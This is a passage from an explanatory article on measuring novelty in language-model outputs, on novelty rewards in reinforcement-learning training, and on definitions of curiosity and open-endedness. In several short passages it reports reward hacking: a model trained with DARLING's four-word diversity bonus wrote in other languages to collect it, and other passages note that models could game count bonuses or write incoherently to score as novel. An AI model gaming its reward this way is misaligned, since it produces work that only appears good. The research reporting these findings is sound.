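Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance that the user asks for another answer, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. If a model gives three answers of quality 8 and only the second repeats an earlier one, the utility is (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 8) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) ≈ 5.4. If all three were the same, the utility would be 3.3.

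The number of groups can rise because the judge model counts a paraphrase as a different answer, or because the answers are bad. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, had the highest count of different answers among the 20 models in the benchmark (6.7 out of 10), but its utility was only 2.8. Gemma 2-2B had a lower count (5.7) and the highest utility (4.6).

Running generated code can settle some questions about its novelty. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) uses execution to measure quality and diversity together. Programs that differ only in their variable names behave identically, so renaming variables doesn't count as diversity. But execution can miss other differences, since two very different algorithms may produce the same output.

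### New compared with what?

All these measures compare an output with something else. Suppose a program has only ever compared time to a thief, and then writes "time is a river" in a batch of thief metaphors. The line is new compared with the batch and the program's earlier output, but it is among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus.

Comparing outputs within a batch takes little computation, but a generator that repeats the same ten ideas in every batch will get the same high score each time. Comparing outputs with an archive of the system's past outputs prevents this. Comparing them with training data or human culture comes closest to measuring what people usually mean by a new idea, but it is the hardest to carry out because a search that misses an earlier version makes an old idea look new. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation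 in LLMs* measured diversity across 45,000 ideas and compared 37,500 with the papers the models had received, but checked only 900 with a wider search.

Evaluators also need to compare models with people before blaming models for a lack of variety. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that the diversity of model outputs alone cannot show whether people who share a model produce more similar ideas than people ordinarily do. Distance from other ideas also doesn't measure an idea's value. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), GPT-4's ideas for new products were more alike than people's, but the further a human idea was from the nearest model idea, the less willing customers were to buy the product.

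### A measure that changes with the generator

In novelty search, the features used to compare outputs normally stay fixed. *DeLeNoX* (Deep Learning Novelty Explorer), which Liapis, Martinez and colleagues introduced in 2013, changes them during the search. They first used it to evolve two-dimensional spaceships. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an object into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the object from the list. In the exploration phase, novelty search compares objects by these lists. In the transformation phase, the program retrains the autoencoder on the novel objects it just found. The retrained autoencoder compresses objects differently, so the next round of exploration rewards different features.

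*Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2022) applied the method to Minecraft buildings of up to 20 × 20 × 20 blocks. The autoencoder compressed each building into 256 numbers. The program removed floating blocks and rejected any building without room for an entrance, but otherwise selected only for novelty. Each experiment ran for ten rounds of 100 generations. Because retraining changes the scale of the novelty scores, the researchers could not compare scores between experiments, so they compared the buildings block by block.

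Without retraining, the buildings stayed varied but remained closest to the ones the search had started with. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder on the final buildings of the latest round, or of all rounds so far, the buildings moved furthest from the starting ones but became more alike. Retraining on the archives of novel buildings from throughout the latest round gave the best balance. The buildings stayed varied and moved slightly further from the start than they did without retraining. The distances between the compressed lists also matched the differences between blocks well, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.53 for retraining on the latest final buildings and 0.35 for retraining on those from all rounds.

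An autoencoder with random, untrained weights produced slightly more varied buildings than the other versions by the block comparison, but they were visibly noisier. No version significantly increased structural complexity. Barthet and colleagues conclude that novelty in the compressed lists does not guarantee variety in the buildings. A changing measure can keep a search moving, but someone still has to check the results with a fixed one.

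### Do the measures agree with people?

Tevet and Berant tested this by asking people to write five responses with different content, then pick one and rephrase it five times. A good measure should give the first set a high score and the second a low one. The table shows the correlation between several measures and the type of set, where 1 would be perfect.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Continuations of three words |
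|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Ratings by other people | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embeddings did much better than word sequences, but people did best. Distinct-n, however, was better at detecting changes in temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Tevet and Berant infer that raising the temperature mostly changes the form of the answers.

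More recent tests give embeddings mixed support. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi score agreed with the majority of human judges 87 percent of the time about which set of proposals was more diverse, although the researchers had confirmed that all the proposals were coherent and on topic. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), embedding distance matched people's ranking of three training methods less well than the researchers' own measure did. Human ratings are imperfect too. The short-story researchers suspected that their raters gave badly written stories lower diversity scores, and Tevet and Berant saw this in their pilot and told later raters to ignore quality.

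Surprise, which some researchers use to reward curious agents, can also measure variety in text. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures variety using a language model's surprise at each response, given the earlier ones. On Tevet and Berant's data, this measure was between 3.7 and 21 percent less accurate than sentence embeddings. It could overrate the variety of some low-diversity sets, which were paraphrases of a dramatic story ending, because the ending itself was hard to predict.

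Automatic measures agree more closely when comparing methods than when scoring single outputs. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared a judge model, embeddings and n-grams across 60 combinations of model, task and method. Average novelty scores from the judge and the embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.91, but agreement was weaker for individual outputs. N-gram measures of diversity were close to their maximum even for sets that the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5. A measure that is good enough to compare two systems can therefore be a poor guide to which single answer is more novel, which matters when developers use it as a training reward.

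### How varied are current models?

*NoveltyBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Out of ten answers to the same prompt, an average of 1.8 were different for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.9 for GPT-4o. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models, even though they all worked or studied at the same institution.

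Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked whether different models also give the same answers. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

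Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will look similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so these shared features don't explain all of the convergence, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

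Schaeffer and colleagues also found a case where a score rose faster than the number of ideas. They asked 15 models for metaphors, then asked again with added instructions, such as to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The poet instruction raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 44 to 120. When a language model labelled the idea behind each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The test may have missed some new ideas, because the labelling model could not classify about 40 percent of the answers to the reworded request, twice the share for the plain request.

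Parikh's census counts exact matches between answers instead of using embeddings or judges. Parikh asked 105 models, up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. When the category was trees, the answer was "oak" 95 percent of the time. In an earlier study of American students, 31 percent named oak first. Across 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of people's. The comparison is imperfect, because the students were listing as many examples as they could and took part around 2004, but the gap is large.

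Parikh scores each model by how improbable its answers are given the answers of all the other models, measured in bits. Scores ranged from 1.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.3 for Phi-4. Errors can also raise the score. In a sample of 22 answers that only Phi-4 gave, 15 were valid. Most of the other seven didn't fit the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. GPT models have become more conventional over successive releases, while some recent Claude models have become less conventional.

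In problem solving too, more accurate models can produce less varied solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested models on problems that can be solved in several ways. On the easier levels, frontier models got 99 percent of the answers right but scored only 0.23 for the variety of their solutions. The small model with the most varied solutions scored 0.57 for variety and got 27 percent right.

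A model whose usual answers vary little may still be able to produce others. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) collected about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models and found that the models could write varied poems but rarely did. In *NoveltyBench*, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the human answers when the user asked for a different answer and the models could see their earlier ones. Asking directly for something unusual may only replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78 percent of all answers.

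## Does a novelty reward improve language models?

Language models give similar answers partly because of how developers train them. Once a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 if an automatic check finds that the answer matches the known solution or passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. This training makes models more accurate, but it can make their answers more alike. Several research groups have added novelty rewards to counter this, and results have mostly improved. In almost all of these systems, novelty supplements the task reward rather than replacing it.

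### One good answer, or one in many

Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the more useful measure when checking answers is cheap, since a user can generate hundreds of programs and keep one that works.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50 percent of tries and problem B in 2 percent. Its average pass@1 is 26 percent, and with 256 tries it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves A in 95 percent of tries and B in 0.05 percent. Average pass@1 has risen to 47.5 percent, but the chance of solving B within 256 tries has fallen from 99 to 12 percent.

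Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one try at each, but the base models they started from solved more when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version within 128 tries. To check whether lucky guesses explained the result, the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to some very hard questions. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them it gave at least one sound chain of reasoning. The researchers concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

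### Why correct answers crowd each other out

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question from the model, often eight. It compares each answer's reward with the group's average and makes the above-average answers more probable. Suppose a model uses one correct method in 30 percent of its answers and another in 3 percent. The common method appears in the group far more often, so training reinforces it more often and makes it more common still. Both methods earn the same reward, so the reward does not offset this effect.

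When all eight answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the correctness reward gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that on questions training had not yet solved, the model still gave fewer different answers than the base model did in the same number of tries. Narrowing on the solved questions had spread to the unsolved ones. By the end, the model had solved fewer of the practice questions during training than the base model could have solved with equally many tries.

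Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion that training adds nothing new. They tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times out of 256 and found that some became solvable during ordinary training. A larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total still fell. (A problem that fails 256 times may still have a tiny chance of success, so not every gain need be a wholly new ability.)

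They attribute the losses to overtraining. If about one answer in eight is correct, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of the model's answers. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model went through the training problems 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth rounds, its pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

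Chen and colleagues' remedy uses no novelty reward and gives most weight to problems with no correct answer in the group. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3 percent to 63.3 percent, whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7 percent. However, GRPO was more accurate on single tries, with a higher pass@1 on all four benchmarks. Stopping early also helps. With one training method, stopping after five passes halved the loss in pass@256 on a science and mathematics benchmark. A novelty reward therefore has to beat these simpler measures, not just ordinary training. Making the model more random everywhere is a poor alternative, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), because easy questions benefit from concentration and only borderline ones need variety.

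### Multiplying quality by difference

Narrowing also affects requests with no single correct answer, such as "write a joke about programming". In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such requests, using another model's quality score as the reward. The number of different answers it gave out of ten on NoveltyBench fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

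Their method, DARLING, supplements the task reward by multiplying each answer's quality by its diversity. A judge model like NoveltyBench's identifies which answers in the group are equivalent, and an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun on "bug" and the other two each differ from all the rest, the four diversities are 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. A joke of quality 0.9 then earns 0.6 if it uses the pun and 0.9 otherwise. An answer of quality 0 earns nothing, however unusual it is.

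The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to a reference model's, after a correction for length.

| Training | Different answers out of 10 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Quality only, without GRPO's usual scaling | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| DARLING, with the usual scaling | 3.35 | 51.6% |
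| DARLING, without it | 5.49 | 55.2% |

"Scaling" is the step in which GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. When all the answers are about equally good, this magnifies meaningless differences. DARLING omits scaling, so the second and last rows differ in two ways. Dropping the scaling alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in win rate but almost none of the added diversity. DARLING did not help on a set of difficult general requests, where it won 31.1 percent of comparisons and quality-only training won 33.9 percent, a gap within the margin of error.

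The results in mathematics are easier to interpret because the scaling makes little difference there. For a model with 4 billion parameters, average pass@1 on four competition benchmarks was 23.4 percent with GRPO and 26.9 percent with DARLING. Pass@128 was 53.4 percent with GRPO and 61.0 percent with DARLING. For a model with 14 billion parameters, DARLING improved pass@1 by 1.9 percentage points and pass@128 by 10.2 points. Rewarding diversity therefore improved single answers too, probably because the model tried more approaches during training.

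The diversity measure mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues replaced the judge with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer, pass@1 in mathematics fell to 22.5 percent, below that of ordinary GRPO. The model had learned to get the bonus by writing in other languages or commenting on how difficult the problem was.

### Counting final answers

In mathematics, a simpler way to tell answers apart is to compare the final results. Song and colleagues found that their models gave fewer than 50 different results per question on average, even over many tries. This let them add the maze robot's count bonus, a multiple of 1/√N, to the correctness reward, where N is now the number of times the model has given that result for that question. The bonus affects only the reasoning that leads to the result, to stop the model from earning it just by writing an unusual number at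 the end.

The models solved more of their training questions with this bonus, but did not consistently do better on new ones. A robot may need to visit a square many times to learn what happens there, whereas a single check shows whether "17" is the right answer. The bonus keeps rewarding the model for answering "17" long after the check has shown it to be wrong. Song and colleagues suspect that repeating wrong answers in this way kept the models from improving consistently on new questions.

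Subtracting a constant from the bonus helped, though not on every measure. With a constant of 0.5, a result gets a positive bonus until the model has given it four times, and a negative one after that. The bonus is switched off when every answer in the group is correct, because it would otherwise penalize the model for repeating the correct answer. At its best point in training, one model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.3 to 41.9 percent in pass@1 and from 62.7 to 64.2 percent in pass@32. For a different model on the same training questions, pass@1 rose from 21.8 to 24.3 percent, but the best pass@32 fell from 47.4 to 44.8 percent.

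If the bonus depends on a count over the whole of training, a model could earn the most by giving the same rare result eight times in one group, then moving on to another rare result in the next. It would explore many results during training but give users eight identical answers. Song and colleagues therefore also tried penalising each answer by the share of its group that repeats it. On unsolved questions, this raised the number of different results in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4, and it usually gave the best pass@32 at the end of training. However, the model can still avoid this penalty by giving the same eight different results every time. Paying a bonus for unique results, instead of penalising repeats, brought no meaningful improvement.

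Other designs do more to protect the task reward. *ExTra* (2026) compares the embedding of each answer with those of earlier ones, and rewards novelty only if the answer is correct. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability, but caps the bonus relative to the original reward and reduces it during training. In both designs, novelty again supplements the task reward. It is hard to know which design is best because nobody has compared such methods on a shared benchmark, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The survey also warns that a model can raise its score on measures of improbable wording by writing incoherently.

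### CURIO: predicting the model's own next state

These methods compare whole answers. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) instead rewards curiosity at individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. It also differs in purpose, because it trains a model while the model works on a single open problem, and only the best solution the model finds counts.

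The system keeps an archive of programs. In each round it picks up to eight of them, has the model write 64 new programs based on each, runs these and scores the results. It then adjusts the model and repeats, for 50 rounds and about 25,600 programs in all. The adjustment strongly favours high scores. For program i, it starts from the coefficient

Aᵢ = wᵢ / (average w of the other programs in the group) − 1

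where wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ), R is the task reward and β sets how strongly high scores count. If three programs have weights of 1, 1 and 4, their coefficients are −0.6, −0.6 and 3. Training makes the tokens of the third program more probable and those of the other two less so. An approach that scores poorly at first but could have led somewhere may vanish early, just as robots on the true route through a deceptive maze left few descendants.

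CURIO adds a bonus in four steps:

1. After each token, the language model has a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. A small network φ encodes the hidden states before and after the token, s(t) and s(t+1).
2. A second small network f receives the first encoded state and the token a(t), and predicts the second encoded state. Its error is

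   e = ½ ‖φ(s(t+1)) − f(φ(s(t)), a(t))‖

3. The program subtracts the round's average error and divides by the standard deviation. It keeps the result only for tokens outside the language model's top k choices. In these experiments k was 1, so the bonus applies wherever the model departed from its most likely token.
4. It multiplies the bonus by a weight η and adds it to the task coefficient. The weight starts at 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the task, and falls along a cosine curve towards a minimum.

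Suppose a token in one of the weaker programs has an error two standard deviations above average. With η = 0.5, its coefficient rises from −0.6 to −0.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.4 (leaving out a correction that keeps the model close to its starting point). Training then makes that unusual token more likely, even though the program scored badly. An error below average lowers the coefficient.

The method adapts the intrinsic curiosity module and again uses curiosity to supplement the task reward. The curiosity bonus cannot help a search that has no task reward. If all the programs in a group score the same, for instance because they all fail, the system discards the group along with its bonus.

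#### What the bonus added

Feng and colleagues compared CURIO with TTT-Discover, a version of the same training with η set to zero. They used three sizes of the Qwen3 model, with 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters, and averaged three runs in each case. The six mathematical tasks were Erdős's minimum overlap problem, three inequalities about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and a problem about Hadamard matrices, which consist of 1s and −1s. The models also wrote programs that remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, and the researchers tested these programs on two datasets, PBMC and Tabula.

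| Task | 8B, no curiosity | 8B, CURIO | 235B, no curiosity | 235B, CURIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380995 | 0.380932 | 0.380918 | 0.380880 |
| Inequality 1 (lower) | 1.50546 | 1.50513 | 1.50376 | 1.50315 |
| Inequality 2 (higher) | 0.9463 | 0.9481 | 0.9562 | 0.9588 |
| Inequality 3 (lower) | 1.4935 | 1.4846 | 1.4561 | 1.4549 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
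| Hadamard matrix (higher) | 0.5809 | 0.6048 | 0.7846 | 0.9284 |
| Denoising score, PBMC (higher) | 0.6842 | 0.7009 | 0.7011 | 0.7156 |
| Denoising score, Tabula (higher) | 0.6468 | 0.7165 | 0.7254 | 0.7408 |

CURIO did better on every task except circle packing, where it tied. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. This consistency is the best evidence that the bonus helps. Most of the mathematical gains are well under 1 percent, although even improvements in the last few decimal places can matter in problems like these.

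The two largest gains need more caution. The 18.3 percent gain on the Hadamard task came from the largest model, while the two smaller models gained 4.1 and 3.4 percent. The 10.8 percent gain in denoising came from the smallest model on the Tabula data, where training without curiosity did unusually badly. Several systems that search without training the model also beat training without curiosity there. ThetaEvolve, another system that trains on the task reward alone, scored 0.7207 there, slightly above CURIO.

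Feng and colleagues report only averages, and note that these do not establish statistical significance. They also chose the starting weight of the bonus by trying several values on most of the same tasks. That favours CURIO somewhat, since the version without curiosity has no weight to tune. The largest weight they tried, 0.8, did worse than no curiosity on some tasks.

#### Prediction error is not a new idea

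It is less clear why the bonus works. Feng and colleagues warn that a high prediction error does not show that an idea is new, that the model has neglected it, or that it will lead to a better solution. The error also depends on how capable the small predictor is and on the language model's hidden states, which change during training. In principle, the encoder could learn to output the same numbers for every state, which would reduce the error to zero. The original curiosity module used an inverse model to shape its features, but CURIO has nothing that guarantees the encoder won't collapse in this way.

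CURIO's programs were more varied by one measure that compares their length, number of lines and set of characters. On the Erdős problem, this measure averaged 411 in the final rounds, against 331 without curiosity. But two programs can differ in all these respects and still use the same mathematical idea. The researchers also varied the weight of the bonus, the type of predictor and the source of the hidden states. None of these tests replaced the prediction errors with random numbers at the same tokens, so some of the benefit may come just from encouraging unlikely tokens.

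### A novelty filter without training

Novelty can also guide a search without changing the language model. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system that evolves programs by having language models rewrite earlier ones. Before running a new program, the system computes an embedding of its code and compares it with those of programs in the same part of the archive. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, another language model judges whether the program is meaningfully different, and the system rejects it if it is not. Running a program can take a lot of compute, as when each one trains a small neural network, so the filter saves compute for programs that might provide new information.

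The filter gives a very unusual program no advantage over one that is just different enough to pass. Novelty does affect which programs become parents. The probability of choosing a program is proportional to a score for its performance multiplied by 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of offspring it already has. Of two equally good programs, one with no offspring is five times as likely to become a parent as one with four. The task score is still the measure of a good program, so novelty is a supplement to it here too.

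In a test on circle packing, filtering by embeddings did substantially better than no filter, while adding the extra judge helped little. ShinkaEvolve beat the earlier system AlphaEvolve on this problem with about 150 programs, where comparable systems typically need thousands. That result reflects the whole system, which also chooses parents carefully and learns which language models suggest the best changes. Lange and colleagues list as a limitation that people must write the objective.

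### Is varied sampling the same as curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that most of this work misuses the word. Schmidhuber, whose designs of 1991 began the field, is among the authors of this November 2026 paper. Raising the temperature, generating many answers or searching a tree of possible arguments changes how a system samples from a language model. It does not change what the model predicts about the world. For a system to count as curious, they require that:

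1. it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions,
2. these predictions improve during the task because of what it observes,
3. it chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them,
4. the improvement lasts after the observations have dropped out of the model's limited input.

A system that is curious in an open-ended way must also choose for itself what to investigate.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. One agent thinks up many varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious agent predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, then runs the experiment that would best distinguish between the hypotheses. Both agents produce variety, but only the curious one uses its predictions to decide what to do next.

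The evidence is a review of how existing systems work, with no new experiments. *CDE* and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) both calculate a curiosity bonus from the model's own answers. Such a bonus measures how unusual an answer is, regardless of what it might reveal about anything else. Voyager, an agent that stores pieces of code that worked, doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions. AlphaEvolve searches widely, but people set the problem and the score. Amayuelas and colleagues also cite Engländer and colleagues, who reported that language model agents discover information in their environment and then fail to act on it.

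One objection is that a language model learns during a task, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its input. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet their first two requirements, but reply that the improvement doesn't determine which action the agent takes and disappears once the observations no longer fit in the input. Another objection is that reinforcement learning changes the model itself. They answer that it usually does so between tasks, too late to affect the next experiment.

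CURIO doesn't fit this last reply neatly, because it updates the model repeatedly during the search. But its predictor models the language model's hidden states, and Feng and colleagues state that it does not model the scientific environment or the evaluator. CURIO therefore fails the first requirement. That may not matter to someone who only wants a better matrix, but it matters more when each trial is slow or costly, because the hard part is then choosing which experiment to run.

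The argument does not show that systems meeting the four requirements would get better results, but it does lead to ways to test this. For example, researchers could let an agent choose between actions that are equally useful for the task, then check whether it prefers the more informative one and whether it loses that preference when they remove the intrinsic reward.

### Taking the task reward away

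A language model rewarded only for novelty could easily earn that reward by writing nonsense. The four-word bonus in DARLING produced irrelevant text even though it was multiplied by a reward for correctness. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* treats it as an open question whether curiosity can guide training for open-ended writing without causing reward hacking.

The systems that come closest to using novelty alone avoid the problem by looking for surprises outside the model. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, which keeps plain-language hypotheses about how an environment responds and revises them as it observes more. It explores with no task reward, and the language model's weights stay fixed. Prediction error worked best as the intrinsic reward, while a reward based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. WorldLLM gets better at predicting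 an environment that people specified, which is different from writing better answers.

AutoDiscovery goes further in choosing its own questions, since it receives data but no research question. A language model rates how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after an experiment on the data, and the change in that rating is the reward that guides the search for further hypotheses. The findings are kept in a record of the search, but the model itself does not learn from them.

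Some methods do train the model without an answer key, but novelty is not their only reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* mainly rewards reasoning that leads consistently to the same answer. This depends on comparing different lines of reasoning, so it adds a curiosity reward to keep the model from producing only one. INTUITOR, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* covers, trains only on an intrinsic reward, the model's confidence in its own answers, which is closer to the opposite of surprise.

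## Can novelty keep a system inventing without end?

Novelty search ends when a robot reaches the exit, and CURIO ends with the best program it has found. Some researchers want an open-ended system, which should never stop producing things that are both new and worth learning from, as natural evolution has done for billions of years. Novelty alone is too weak a test, because a system can produce trivial variations forever. Researchers have therefore tried to define what else such a system needs, and have built systems that invent their own problems.

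### New to an observer who keeps learning

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict a system's next products. In their example, a student reads the papers of a research laboratory in order. Let ℓ(t, T) be the student's average error in predicting paper T after reading the first t papers. The laboratory is open-ended for this student if it meets two conditions:

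- Its papers are novel. If the student stops reading at paper t, there is always something harder to come: for every T > t there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Its papers are learnable. More reading always helps: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose a student who has read t papers has an error of T − t on the Tth paper. After reading 10 papers, the student has an error of 10 on the 20th and 20 on the 30th. The papers are novel because the error grows for later papers. If the student reads 15 papers instead, the error on the 20th falls to 5, so the papers are also learnable.

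Random noise fails the first condition. Someone watching static on a television soon learns that all pictures are equally likely, and after that the pictures never get harder to predict. A television that is constantly switched to new, arbitrary channels fails the second condition. Each switch may bring novelty, but the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

A fixed repertoire fails in the same way as static. Suppose a system picks at random from ten stored ideas. Once the observer knows all ten, the average surprise stays at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per pick, however long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues apply this argument to language models trained on a fixed dataset, since an observer who could model the dataset would eventually stop being surprised. They accept that the argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data, or when something outside the model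 checks its ideas.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human Go players, kept finding strategies that defeated even people who had studied its earlier ones, so Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for experts. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it, and an average player would eventually stop learning from it. The observer's memory also matters. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles will at first find them both novel and learnable, but a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, despite having read more.

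The definition accounts for interest only implicitly, through the observer's choice of error measure. For example, a student who wants to predict a paper's method can choose a measure that ignores its font. The observer must choose this measure before seeing the system. Leaving the choice to the observer makes the definition general, but it also leaves open what the observer should care about, which is the most important question for anyone building such a system.

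### Information that improves the reward

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (June 2026) argue that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They base their definition on usefulness instead, asking how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward.

They study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward, and nothing else changes. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment. The "bit-equivalent" of an average reward ρ is

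B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A that earn at least ρ on average

where I(θ; A) is the information about θ that the choice of action carries. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its rewards, averaged over its first T choices, grow at least in proportion to T.

A machine with eight levers is not open-ended, because naming the best lever never takes more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The agent could gain unlimited information by measuring each lever's payout to more decimal places, but the extra digits would not help it choose. Even an unlimited supply of levers does not make the machine open-ended if their payouts are independent, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of choices, which is about 20 bits after a million choices.

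Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that does qualify. It has an endless row of switches, and the agent turns on any finite number of them at each step. Each switch that is on adds its own hidden value to the reward. These values follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about one in six is positive. To earn more, the agent has to learn about more switches. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that acts on a random guess drawn from the agent's beliefs, fails here because any such guess makes infinitely many untested switches look good, when an untested switch loses 1 on average. An agent that considers only the first M switches can't use more than M bits. An agent that starts with a few switches and considers more over time succeeds if it follows a suitable schedule. The rewards don't need to grow without limit, since a version with rewards of 0 or 1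 also qualifies.

Under the 2024 definition, a stream of ever more surprising theorems is open-ended for a mathematician who can learn from it, whereas under the 2026 definition the theorems count only if someone needs them to earn more reward. Because the 2026 definition replaces the observer with a reward, it can't be used to assess a system that has no reward. It also covers only bandit problems so far, which excludes mazes, obstacle courses and anything else where actions change the situation.

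### Problems that are neither too easy nor too hard

One way to keep novelty learnable is to let problems and solutions develop together. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that designs obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while it trains neural networks to cross them. Each course has its own network, and the first course is flat. POET then repeats these steps:

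1. Choose courses on which the network already scores at least 200, and alter copies of them, for instance by widening the gaps. This gives 512 candidate courses.
2. Discard any candidate on which its starting network scores below 50 (too hard for now) or above 300 (too easy). Give priority to the most novel of the rest.
3. Train every network on its own course.
4. Try the networks on one another's courses, and replace a course's network if another does better.

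When the collection is full, new courses replace the oldest ones. The first two steps extend the minimal criterion, a basic test that candidates had to pass in some versions of novelty search.

Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had invented and solved, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, and trained new networks directly on each course five times. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while a solution needs 230. The networks had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, since falling costs 100 points. Building up to the same courses gradually also failed, and POET's success depended on moving networks between courses. The comparison favours POET because it used courses that POET had already solved. It shows that POET solved courses that direct training could not, but not that POET could solve any hard course a person might choose.

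POET also needs a hand-written reward. The walker earns 130 points per unit of distance, minus small penalties for tilting and motor effort. Novelty helps select the courses, but this score is used to train the networks and determine which courses are too easy or too hard. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that balancing creativity with optimisation was still difficult in the original demonstration.

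### A language model as the judge of interest

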